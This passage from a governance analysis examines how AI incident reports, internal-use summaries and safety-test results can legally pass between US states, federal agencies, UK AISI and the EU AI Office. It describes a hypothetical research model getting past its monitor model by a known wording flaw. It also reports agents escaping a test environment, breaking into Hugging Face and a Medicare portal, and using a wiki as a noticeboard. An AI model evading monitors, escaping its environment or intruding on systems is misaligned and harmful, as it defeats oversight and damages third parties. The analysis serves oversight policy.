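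One Illinois exemption may contain a drafting error. The Act exempts from public-records requests any employee report made "under Section 30". In the Senate's version, the section on employees' reports was Section 20, and Section 30 provided only that the Act's duties add to those in other laws. A court would probably read the exemption to cover employees' reports, as legislators must have intended. A cautious official might still hesitate to circulate a whistleblower's report, because its protection would depend on that reading.

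New York gives its officials much more freedom. They may weigh the severity of an incident, continuing risks, legal obligations, the need to coordinate and the availability of information, among other factors. They may consider the risk to trade secrets but don't have to. The law does not define "other governmental entities" or limit the phrase geographically. It surely covers other New York agencies and the federal government, and very likely other states. In ordinary language it also covers foreign governments, although a developer could argue that a state legislature would have said so if it wanted a financial regulator to send company secrets abroad.

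New York could thus become the easiest source of internal-use summaries for everyone else. It can send its summaries to Washington, while it is unclear whether California can, and the two states' summaries will often describe the same companies and models. Unlike California's law, New York's covers only models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in the state, but that would exclude few of the largest developers, if any. Nobody can know whether New York will use its discretion to share the summaries until the first ones arrive in 2027.

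### The exemption may not follow the copy

New York's exemption protects a shared copy only inside the state, because it is an exemption from New York's own freedom-of-information law, which does not govern records held by California or federal agencies.

If New York sends Cal OES a summary and a reporter requests it from California, California's exemption for such reports may not apply. The exemption covers a report of assessments made "pursuant to Section 22757.12", California's filing requirement, and the developer wrote New York's copy to satisfy a different law. Cal OES would still have good arguments for withholding the summary, because other exemptions protect trade secrets and sensitive official information. But it would have to make those arguments, perhaps in court, whereas it need only cite subdivision (f) to withhold a copy filed under California law. Illinois has the same problem,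 since its exemption refers to summaries filed under its own Act.

Before sending a document, a sensible New York official would check how the recipient's law treats it. That treatment may differ from state to state, which gives agencies a practical reason to share less than their powers allow.

### When a federal rule replaces the state report

All three laws let a developer meet its duty to report incidents by following a federal rule instead. This spares companies from reporting the same incident several times in different formats, but it could also mean that states don't receive the reports.

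In California, Cal OES may adopt a regulation that designates a federal law, regulation or guidance document. The federal text must set incident reporting standards at least substantially equivalent to California's and be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk, but it does not have to require developers to report to California. Once a developer declares that it will follow the federal standard, California treats it as compliant for as long as it does so. If the federal government receives a report that a model deceived its developers, California officials might not learn of it unless a federal official chooses to share it.

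A "guidance document" can qualify as a designated standard, so a standard that is voluntary under federal law could become binding on a developer that opts into it. Failing to meet the designated standard violates the California law. California would have trouble detecting a violation, because its attorney general would have to show that a company had not properly reported to a federal agency, and the state would not have received those reports.

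New York closed this gap by requiring a developer that follows a designated federal standard to send the New York office a copy of each incident report at the same time as it sends the original to the federal authorities. The state therefore doesn't depend on federal officials' willingness or legal power to share. The same requirement would probably help California more than a broader sharing provision, because California law can't oblige a federal agency to share anything.

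The three laws also differ in how much a federal rule can replace. California's clause covers only "this section", which deals with incident reports, so developers would still have to file the internal-use summaries required by section 22757.12. New York's clause covers only the subdivision on incidents. Illinois lets a developer comply with "this Act", including its duty to file internal-use summaries, by following the federal rule.

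Illinois could thus lose its summaries as well as its incident reports. The Act treats a developer as compliant only "to the extent" that it meets the federal standard. Illinois could argue that a federal rule on incidents therefore satisfies only the state duty on incidents, but the phrase may instead refer to how well the company follows the federal rule. To guard against a weak federal rule, the Illinois agency may designate only one that also requires independent audits substantially equivalent to the state's own.

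None of these clauses appears to be in use yet. Cal OES's reporting page explains how developers file incident reports and summaries but lists no designated federal alternative. The New York and Illinois laws have not yet taken effect. Illinois requires its agency to designate one or more federal rules ("shall"), while California and New York only permit it ("may"), but the Illinois agency can hardly comply until a rule meets the conditions.

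If a designated federal rule were later repealed, California would have to revoke its own regulation before the developer was clearly back under the state's reporting duty. That would take longer than the federal repeal, which can happen in a day, as it did with the 2023 reporting order.

### What federal officials may do with a report

A federal agency can receive reports from a state or directly from a company. Federal law then determines whether the agency may share them with other agencies or with states, and whether it may withhold them from the public.

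The Trade Secrets Act, section 1905 of the federal criminal code, makes it a crime for a federal employee to disclose trade secrets and certain other confidential business information learned on the job if the disclosure is "not authorized by law". The penalty is a fine, up to a year in prison, or both, and the employee loses the job. A statute can authorise disclosure, and so can a regulation that Congress empowered an agency to make. If Congress wrote a sharing provision into a future AI reporting law, an official who followed it would not violate the Act. Without one, a federal employee who wanted to send a developer's report to Illinois would have to find authority elsewhere, and would risk these penalties if the agency's lawyers were wrong about it.

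The Act applies to federal employees, not state employees. Once a copy lawfully reached the Illinois state government, only Illinois law and any promise the state had made would protect it. A federal agency therefore has good reason to insist on a written agreement, and a developer has good reason to ask for one.

Exemption 4 of the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets a federal agency refuse a public request for trade secrets, or for confidential commercial or financial information obtained from a person or organisation outside the federal government. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the US Supreme Court held that such information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government received it under an assurance of privacy. A developer's account of its internal monitoring should easily meet the first condition.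 An agency can meet the second by promising confidentiality when it asks for the report.

The Supreme Court had already decided, in *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979), that FOIA's exemptions allow agencies to withhold documents but do not require them to. Exemption 4 therefore works much like the public-records exemptions in the three state laws. It lets a federal agency withhold an incident report forwarded by California from a competitor who requests it, but does not stop the agency from sharing the report with another federal agency. A company that wants disclosure prohibited has to rely on the Trade Secrets Act or a law with its own confidentiality clause.

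The Defense Production Act has such a clause, and it is stricter than anything in the state laws. Congress passed the Act in 1950 to let the president direct industry for national defence, and section 705 lets the government demand information from companies. If a company asks for the information to be kept confidential, officials may not disclose it unless the president determines that withholding it is contrary to the interest of national defence. An official who wilfully breaks this rule can face a $10,000 fine and a year in prison.

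So the company can trigger the restriction by asking, and only a presidential determination can lift it. Apart from that presidential override, this is close to originator consent. It is debatable whether giving the information to another federal agency counts as disclosure, but giving it to a state or foreign government almost certainly does.

### The reporting order of 2023

These distinctions mattered for a little over a year, when the federal government used the Defense Production Act to demand reports on frontier models. President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110, of 30 October 2023, told the Department of Commerce to require information from companies developing, or intending to develop, the most powerful models. The initial threshold was 10^26 training operations, which the state laws now use too. Companies had to describe their training plans, who owned and held the model weights,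 how they protected them, and the results of safety tests in which staff tried to make a model misbehave.

The order's reporting duty began with development, before any release, so the federal government could have learned about a model that a company meant to keep for itself. The EU's model report and the states' transparency reports are weakest on such models. The order mainly covered training, security and tests, however, and did not require a regular account of how a company's staff were using the model, which an internal-use summary should include.

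In January 2024 the White House said that Commerce had begun to use these powers. That September the department proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly, but it never finalised the rule. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, which removed the programme's basis. The revocation presumably did not free officials to circulate what companies had already sent, because the confidentiality clause is in the Act and protects information obtained under it even if the order that prompted the request is later revoked.

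If the programme had survived, states would have had difficulty getting reports from it. California could have sent Commerce an incident report and received nothing in return, because the company would have requested confidentiality and a president was unlikely to make the formal finding needed to share its report with a state emergency office. A law that compels the fullest reports may also make them the hardest to share. That restriction might be worth accepting if companies would otherwise file nothing, but a legislature drafting a new law can avoid it by naming the authorities that may receive the reports.

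### The federal gap and the bill to fill it

Congress had not replaced the order with a similar duty by the summer of 2026. When Pritzker signed the Illinois Act that July, he said that "Congress and the president ought to be passing similar legislation", and blamed special interests for their reluctance. WTTW describes the Act as part of a push for states to build a national framework in place of federal rules. So a federal agency that wanted compulsory reports on internal use had to rely on a state to share them.

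The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, the federal bill that Kwon and Casper analyse, would require developers to give the Department of Energy their code, training data and model weights on request. The department would then hold the best information, including what could be some of the most sensitive files any government has collected from AI companies. The bill covers companies that develop advanced systems "for use in interstate or foreign commerce", which Kwon and Casper think would arguably include a company that builds one only to automate its own research.

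Congress would get annual updates to the plan for the programme, but these are not copies of the developers' files. Unless the final law also names other recipients, the Trade Secrets Act would make the department's staff reluctant to share with the states. Caution would be reasonable for a model's weights, since their theft would do far more harm than the theft of a summary. A short finding that a developer's monitoring had failed would be less risky to share. Lawmakers could let the department send such findings to the states while keeping the code and weights in Washington.

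The bill would probably not end developers' duties to the states either. The state clauses require a federal standard for reporting incidents, but the duties Kwon and Casper describe are to take part in evaluations and supply materials on request. Unless Congress added incident reporting or overrode the state laws, companies would keep filing incident reports with California, New York and Illinois. The Department of Energy might then need those reports to decide which internal models to ask about, and all three states could lawfully send them.

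## What AI security institutes can pass abroad

The American counterpart of the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a federal body that examines unreleased models under voluntary agreements, and no law compels developers to submit them. It recently changed its name from CAISI to CAISSI. The new name appears on its National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) web page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, and in an Associated Press story of 8 November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). UK AISI also works through voluntary agreements, and in August 2026 Britain had still not announced mandatory testing before release, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*.

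When a law compels a company to file a report, officials check that law to see who else may read it. Officials at an institute must also check their promises to the developer, which may include a promise not to share its material without its permission (originator consent). An official at UK AISI bound by such a promise would need the developer's agreement before sending the material to Washington, even if every British statute allowed the transfer. If the official broke the promise, the developer could sue.

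### The published terms

The memorandum between the two institutes dates from 1 April 2024, and the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024) summarises it. The institutes intend to develop a common approach to evaluating models, test at least one publicly accessible model together, explore staff exchanges, and share information about all their activities. They will share this information "in accordance with national laws and regulations, and contracts", a condition that the technology secretary repeated to MPs in the UK Parliament's *UK-US Partnership on AI safety research* (2024).

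The word "contracts" in the memorandum means that it does not override a contract forbidding UK AISI to pass on a company's material. Developers can therefore limit what is shared under the memorandum, even though they did not sign it.

The summary lists no information that either institute must share, no procedure for obtaining a developer's consent, and no limit on how long a recipient may keep a file. UK AISI's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership* includes an agreement to "share model access". This could mean that one institute may let the other use a model a developer has lent it, or only that both will ask the developer for access. The White House's *Memorandum of Understanding*, a later agreement between the two governments, has a clause on the institutes' partnership. The clause covers measurement practices, a better understanding of the most advanced models' capabilities, and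 staff exchanges, but it does not mention developers' files.

The US partnerships that Anthropic and OpenAI began in 2024 now "reflect updated MOUs", according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). In May 2026 CAISI announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, and developers had frequently supplied versions with reduced or no safeguards. Evaluators from across the government may take part, and the agreements support testing in classified environments. Developers have therefore accepted fairly wide circulation within the federal government. The announcement contains no confidentiality terms and no mention of foreign recipients.

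A cooperative research and development agreement would leave less to negotiation, because the federal statute on such agreements forbids an agency to disclose a partner's confidential commercial information and allows it to protect some jointly produced results for up to five years. NIST lists one between CAISI and OpenMined, a non-profit. The agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI are called "MOUs", which suggests they are looser. If so, the protection of the companies' material depends on what the parties wrote and on the Trade Secrets Act.

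In June 2026 a House committee advanced a bill to put the centre into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Such a law could name the foreign institutes that may receive the centre's results. For now, the White House has not published the framework it uses to vet models before release, and only a select group of companies would know the details, Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*.

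The UK government has published its memoranda with AI companies, beginning with the *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025). The later *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* mentions a possible "technical information sharing programme" with UK AISI and the prospect of wider knowledge across government about what models can do. It is not legally binding and is "without prejudice to any binding agreements", so any enforceable promise about OpenAI's secrets must be in another document. According to UK AISI, the memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere all include commitments to work with the institute, and a research partnership with Google DeepMind provides shared access to data.

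Anthropic signed its memorandum with the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, but the institute is now part of the Cabinet Office, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute*. If a binding agreement gives access only to the old department's staff, it will have to be amended or interpreted broadly to cover the institute.

### British law behind the contracts

English law protects a company's secrets even without a signed agreement. In *Coco v AN Clark* (1968), a judge set out the usual test for breach of confidence. The information must be confidential in nature, and the recipient must have received it in circumstances that implied a duty to keep it secret and have used or disclosed it without permission. The judge left open whether the owner must also have suffered harm. A developer's account of its monitoring, given to an institute for a safety test, would easily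 meet the first two conditions.

The UK Supreme Court applied similar reasoning to the government in *Ingenious Media* (2016), after a senior tax official briefed two journalists off the record about a company's film investment schemes. The court held that officials who receive confidential information through a legal power or public duty generally may not use it for other purposes. If UK AISI received a monitoring design in order to judge its safety, it might lawfully pass the design to CAISSI for the same purpose, but probably not to a foreign regulator that was considering a fine. The duty also gives way to a strong enough public interest, so it would be a weak reason not to warn another country of an imminent attack.

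The Official Secrets Act 1989 mainly restrains individual officials. Under section 3, a civil servant or government contractor commits an offence by making a damaging disclosure, without lawful authority, of confidential information that came from another state. The maximum sentence is two years. But a civil servant acting in accordance with her official duty has lawful authority. If her superiors decided to send CAISSI's results to Ottawa, she would commit no crime by sending them, although Britain might break a promise to Washington and the developer. The Act covers a company's trade secrets only if they concern one of its subjects, such as defence, intelligence, international relations or crime.

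Three exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act 2000 would help UK AISI refuse a request from the public. Section 41 covers information that an authority obtained from someone else and could not disclose without an actionable breach of confidence. Section 43 covers trade secrets and other material whose release would harm commercial interests, and section 27 covers confidential information from other states. Under sections 43 and 27, the authority must release the material unless the public interest in withholding it outweighs the public interest in releasing it.

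UK AISI produces its own test results, so it may not have "obtained" them from anyone. Section 41 might then protect only the developer's material within them. The text of the institute's contracts raises the same problem, since both sides agreed the terms. UK AISI would have to justify withholding anything section 41 doesn't cover under section 43 or another exemption, such as the one for national security.

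Section 27 protects copies received from other jurisdictions better than the US state laws, whose exemptions may not cover a report that a developer filed in another state. It covers information from any territory outside the UK, so it would probably protect a summary that New York sent to London in confidence. As in the United States, though, none of these exemptions stops the institute from sending a document to another government.

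### Testing together and passing a file

In late 2024 the two institutes, both then called AI Safety Institutes, jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each ran its own tests, which complemented the other's, and they published the findings together. UK AISI lists both joint tests among its pre-deployment evaluations and dates the o1 report to 18 December 2024.

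Exercises like these require less sharing than the word "joint" suggests, because the developer gives each institute access under a separate agreement. Each learns about the model first-hand, and the two can compare methods and published results without either giving the other a file it could not have obtained from the developer.

Passing a file is harder. Suppose CAISSI finds a way to make an unreleased model ignore its safeguards, and UK AISI has never had access to that model. Before sending UK AISI the method, CAISSI has to check whether the Trade Secrets Act and its contract with the developer allow it. It may also need permission from other agencies whose evaluators took part. If any of the work was classified, UK AISI's staff would need the right clearances. The UK would then have to promise not to pass the method on without permission.

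Companies have continued to work with both institutes in parallel. In September 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI published accounts of the two institutes' tests of their classifiers. According to Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*, the work relied on deep access to the developers' systems. UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* presents the work as a way to inform governments and help developers strengthen their systems. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* announced partnerships with both governments.

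The institutes' joint evaluation of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was an easier case because anyone could use the model. CAISI (2026) published the results in July, a week after the model's release. In a simulated attack against a company network, Kimi K3 reached on average step 17 of 32, while the most cyber-capable American models reached step 28.5.

That comparison probably drew on more privileged access. The institutes tested closed American models with their system-level safeguards disabled, which the public cannot do. The written results on the attack give an average for the leading American models without naming them, and add that the most capable models completed the whole attack in six or seven of ten attempts. Institutes could pass on conclusions about unreleased models in the same way, if the group covered enough companies that none could be identified.

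Two institutes can test a model in parallel only if the developer gives both access. Anthropic gave US bodies access to Mythos 5.1 before its release on 1 September 2026, but did not give UK AISI access. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to a parliamentary committee that "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model", according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold further models from UK AISI until US officials had reviewed them. An unnamed senior official told Politico that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out".

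That claim does not rule out testing abroad, because de Zoete also wrote that his institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release. The request may have determined the order in which governments saw a model rather than whether Britain saw it. In October Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, said the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. He added that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

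So a developer's home government, like the developer, can have an informal veto over what is shared. If the US government does not want a company to show a model to the UK government, CAISSI is unlikely to send the UK its test results. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) describes British fears that only the US government would review frontier models. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISSI's staff to report informally to a White House office. That would make it even harder for the centre to share information against the administration's wishes.

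Foreign institutes also used to learn a good deal from the American centre's research, but ABC News reports that the centre has stopped publishing it and that Congress began asking why in August. UK AISI has sometimes kept even the existence of a test private, so authorities abroad may not know there are results to ask for. When an MP asked in January 2026 which companies had given the institute early access, Narayan replied that the government gives no running commentary on models being tested, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

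### What the network exchanges

The international network has dropped "safety" from its name and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. According to UK AISI, its members met in Seoul in July 2026 to continue outlining good practice in evaluation. The network has also published a list of key practices and open questions. Thurnherr recommends that institutes share such material by default. It reveals no company's secrets, and it helps an institute in Tokyo run a test whose results an institute in London can interpret. But it covers only methods, so a member that learns how to test a monitoring system still has to persuade a developer to allow the test.

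More sensitive exchanges happen between pairs of countries. Under a May 2026 memorandum, Australia and Britain aim to share information about emerging capabilities and risks, according to the Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety* (2026). Britain and Canada went further in October. In a statement published in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, they promised better arrangements for sharing information, including "appropriate Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting". The Five Eyes is an intelligence partnership of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Britain and the United States.

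Intelligence channels have secure systems and a strong custom of originator consent, so they suit descriptions of flaws that attackers could use. But they exclude the AI Office and network members such as France, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Material sent through them may also be hard to release for a regulator to use as evidence. CAISI has a further reason not to send files to Brussels, because NIST lists guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" among CAISI's tasks.

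### A worked example

Suppose that in May 2027 a company in San Francisco is using an unreleased model to automate its research. Engineers in its New York and Chicago offices also use the unreleased model, but nobody in Europe does. An older model, which the company sells in Europe, monitors everything the unreleased model tries to do.

Before the older model's release, UK AISI found that the model would approve harmful actions if requests were worded in a certain way. The company fixed the version it sells, but its researchers kept using an unfixed copy as their monitor. In March CAISSI tested the research model and found that it was very good at hacking. In April the research model used the same wording to get past the monitor during ordinary work. The company judged this a critical safety incident and reported it to all three states.

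| Authority | What it holds | What it does not know |
|---|---|---|
| California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) | Incident report; internal-use summary | That the company had known of the flaw; CAISSI's hacking results |
| New York's office in the Department of Financial Services | Incident report; internal-use summary | The same |
| Illinois's emergency management agency | Incident report; internal-use summary | The same |
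| EU AI Office | Model report on the older model; the company's safety framework | That the research model exists |
| CAISSI | Results of hacking tests on the research model | How the company monitors the model; the incident |
| UK AISI | The wording that got past the older model | That the research model exists; that an unfixed copy is in use |

A UK AISI official who read the incident report would recognise the wording and know that the company had been told about the flaw but had left it in its own monitor.

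The next table shows whether published laws and agreements provide for each transfer. It leaves out developer consent, which could permit almost any transfer. "Expressly allowed" means that a provision names the recipient or a category that includes it, even if officials must first weigh the risks. "On conditions" means that a provision or agreement allows the transfer if the parties meet further requirements. "Not addressed" means that no published provision covers the transfer. A question mark marks an entry that a developer could plausibly dispute.

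| Sender and document | To Cal OES | To New York | To Illinois | To AI Office | To CAISSI | To UK AISI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cal OES: incident report | – | Not addressed | Not addressed | Not addressed | Expressly allowed | Not addressed |
| Cal OES: internal-use summary | – | Not addressed | Not addressed | Not addressed | Not addressed | Not addressed |
| New York: either document | Expressly allowed | – | Expressly allowed | Expressly allowed (?) | Expressly allowed | Expressly allowed (?) |
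| Illinois: incident report | Not addressed | Not addressed | – | Not addressed | Expressly allowed | Not addressed |
| Illinois: internal-use summary | Not addressed | Not addressed | – | Not addressed | Not addressed | Not addressed |
| AI Office: model report | On conditions (?) | On conditions | On conditions (?) | – | Not addressed | Not addressed |
| CAISSI: test results | Not addressed | Not addressed | Not addressed | Not addressed | – | On conditions |
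| UK AISI: test results | Not addressed | Not addressed | Not addressed | Not addressed | On conditions | – |

Of the 40 transfers, 28 are not addressed. Seven are expressly allowed, and five of those start in New York. The AI Office's three conditional transfers depend on a confidentiality arrangement under Article 78(5), which covers only foreign regulatory authorities. Transfers between the two institutes depend on the 2024 memorandum, which makes them subject to national law and the institutes' contracts with the company.

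Where a row lists no specific rule on sharing, the effect depends on the agency. A Californian official can argue that agencies may cooperate unless a law forbids it. The AI Office has a general duty of confidentiality, so for its staff a missing permission is close to a ban. CAISSI's staff risk prosecution if they disclose trade secrets without authority, and UK AISI would face a claim for breach of confidence.

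The table omits national authorities inside the EU because they would hold none of these reports, and they have little reason to ask the AI Office for them until December 2027.

UK AISI could get the incident report most directly from New York, if the "other governmental entities" New York may share it with include foreign ones. Otherwise, any of the three states could send the report to CAISI, which could ask its lawyers whether it may forward the report. The company's contract with CAISI might not restrict a report that came from a state, but the Trade Secrets Act still would if the report contained trade secrets.

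UK AISI could instead send its finding to the US government, if its contract with the company allows that. But it believes the company has fixed the flaw, so it has no reason to offer the finding until someone asks.

CAISSI is best placed to assemble the case. It has the hacking results, all three states may send it their incident reports, and UK AISI may be able to supply the finding. CAISSI could then see that a model skilled at hacking had exploited a flaw the company already knew about. But it could not order the company to replace the monitor, and no published provision covers sending its results to California, whose attorney general can sue over a misleading statement about catastrophic risk. CAISSI also has a budget of only $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's, and no permanent leader, according to ABC News.

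A clause in the company's agreements with the two institutes, allowing each to tell the other about any flaw in a model that monitors the company's internal work, would have been simpler. CAISSI would then have had UK AISI's finding before it tested the research model in March, and could have asked which version of the monitor the company was using on it.

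## Whether governments were told about the incidents of 2026

In that example the company reports its incident promptly, and the problems arise later, between authorities. In two real incidents of 2026, the problems arose earlier. In June an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government health portal, and the government did not hear about it until September. In July OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, and *Hack de Hugging Face* (Rahmoune, 2026) reported that OpenAI took nearly a week to realise it.

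Whether confidentiality rules did any harm in these cases depends on who knew what, and when.

### The Medicare portal

The Australian record is unusually full because Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages on 23 November, after a senator asked for them. According to ACS's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, a timeline drawn from these documents, an internal OpenAI agent without the public models' safeguards was researching medical spending in the early hours of 19 June. (It was still 18 June in the United States, the date Prime Minister Anthony Albanese later gave.) The agent failed to get non-public data from a government institute, then hacked into the portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. It read parts of internal program files and wrote a small test file to the server. OpenAI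 found no evidence that it had reached patient records.

OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review that covered billions of past runs. On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address for tip-offs from the public. Staff found the email the next afternoon and confirmed the flaw on 15 September, after a weekend. That evening they told the Australian Signals Directorate, a digital intelligence agency, and took the portal offline. The prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the breach on 19 September.

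The institute might have waited longer to hear if someone in Gallagher's office hadn't asked whether Services Australia had involved it. Garrett McDonald, the agency's security chief, said it had not, because staff had concentrated on checking and fixing the flaw. He offered to contact the institute the following week, and Gallagher's office suggested Monday because people would ask when the institute found out. Nobody in the exchange mentioned a rule against telling it. The institute, an Australian body with an obvious interest in runaway agents, learned of this one late because it was nobody's job to include it.

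The documents show that the government wanted secrecy. A brief for the minister called the incident "classified". On 18 September, when officials feared that OpenAI might announce the breach first, McDonald wrote that he would ask the company to publish nothing without mutual agreement. ACS does not report whether OpenAI accepted. Such a promise would have kept the news from the public and from foreign governments that learn of incidents from the press, but not from other Australian agencies.

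Albanese told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company had taken "way too long" to inform the government, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*. Andrew Charlton, an assistant minister, said that incident reports should be timely, complete and correctly addressed, and that OpenAI's report met none of these standards. Yet government sources thought OpenAI was unlikely to have broken Australian law, according to The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI*. If they are right, OpenAI probably had no legal duty to report sooner. The government hopes to pass a law on AI safety standards in early 2027.

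### Hugging Face

The second case began while OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more advanced one it had not yet released, according to Swissinfo's *Bruselas dice que tiene "buena colaboración" con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético*. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* reports that on 9 July an agent found a previously unknown flaw in software that supplied code packages to the test environment, and used it to reach the internet. The agents then attacked Hugging Face's production systems. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 of their actions.

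Hugging Face contained the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July, without knowing who was responsible. By then it had told law enforcement, but The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* does not name the country. OpenAI publicly acknowledged its models' involvement on 21 July.

On 23 July, a European Commission spokesman confirmed that the Commission had received a notification from OpenAI. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its own models had broken into three organisations. The next day, Commission officials said that both companies had informed them before the incidents became public, according to the Indian Express article *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. In OpenAI's case, the officials presumably meant before its announcement of 21 July, since Hugging Face had already made the attack public.

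None of these accounts gives the date when the American, British or French government learned of the attack. OpenAI or Hugging Face may still have told them, and the law enforcement agency that Hugging Face contacted may well have been in one of those countries. California's officials knew enough at some point to say that the incident fell below the state's reporting threshold. Every government could read about the attack from 16 July and about OpenAI's part in it from 21 July, so after that confidentiality could have kept only the details from them.

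| Delay | Length | Where it arose | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare: from the breach to OpenAI's record of it | Up to 54 days | Inside the company | OpenAI found the breach only when it reviewed past runs |
| Medicare: from that record to the email | At least 29 days | Between company and government | None |
| Medicare: from the email to the Signals Directorate | 5 days | Inside Services Australia | A public inbox, a weekend and technical checks |
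| Medicare: from the Signals Directorate to the AI Safety Institute | 4 days | Between Australian agencies | Staff put checks and repairs first |
| Hugging Face: from the attack to OpenAI's discovery | Nearly a week | Inside the company | OpenAI was slow to take the alert seriously |
| Hugging Face: from the discovery to the notice to Brussels | Probably a few days | Between company and government | None |

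No source on either case attributes any of these delays to a confidentiality rule, and none describes a delay between one country's government and another's. In the Medicare case, the AI Safety Institute heard of the breach 92 days after it happened, and for the first 83 of those days OpenAI had not told anyone in the Australian government. No account mentions a foreign authority that knew before Australia did.

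However, the two cases are a weaker test of confidentiality than this suggests, because both became public. An incident that stayed in one authority's files because the rules forbade sharing it would be much less likely to become public, since neither that authority nor the one that never received the report would have much to tell a journalist. The cases show that companies can fail to notice or report an incident for weeks, but not how often an authority receives a report on time and then doesn't share it.

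### What the AI Office asked, and what it still didn't know

The AI Office first used its new enforcement powers in August. On 26 August, Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported the first requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August, which can't be right if Euractiv already knew of them. The later date may come from a LinkedIn post that weekend by Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible.

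The requests came in two sets. The first, on safety and security, went to some developers of the most advanced models. Its questions covered how they stop people or an AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with security advice from outsiders, and how they monitor a model's use after release. The second, on copyright and training data, went to more than 30 companies. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, treats the two sets as one and reports that more than 30 companies received questions on both safety and training.

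The Commission confirmed the requests on 1 September but did not name the recipients, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). Rhein-Zeitung's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic* (2026) reported that in October Virkkunen named OpenAI and Anthropic and mentioned several Chinese firms. The Commission made the requests under Article 91 of the AI Act. A company that ignores one or gives a misleading answer risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover.

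By Virkkunen's account, the monitoring questions were about models already on the market. But the Medicare agent was internal, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were undergoing an internal test. The question about theft comes closer to covering internal use, because a model could try to steal itself before its release, and the full letters may contain more questions than she described. Still, the first use of these powers seems to have focused on models after release, when outsiders can already see the most.

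On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions about how many incidents there had been, which of them happened in Europe and which models were involved. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen said that the companies had filed incident reports but that the Commission still had no overall view. It had learned of some cases from the press. She said this was because companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing, and she did not mention confidentiality.

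Two smaller cases fit her account. Between 11 May and 2 July, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems used DseWiki, a German website for developers, as a noticeboard. ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026) reports that four security researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents. On 7 September the Commission confirmed that it had an incident report from OpenAI but would not say when it had arrived, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI reported the agents' behaviour before it became public. In this case, confidentiality harms the public rather than another authority.

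By mid-September, OpenAI had sent no formal report on the other incident, which is named after the RubyGems software library. The AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with the company, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles*. The Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it.

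It is unclear whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face attack. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, thinks the attack probably falls outside the duty, because Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act exempts testing before a model reaches the market. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers it reportable but warns that future incidents may not be. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* says the Act does not apply during testing but does apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The exemption also seems to fit the unreleased model better than GPT-5.6 Sol, which Swissinfo does not describe as unreleased. If Küsters is right, OpenAI's notice in July was voluntary, and another company could leave a similar attack unreported without breaking the Act.

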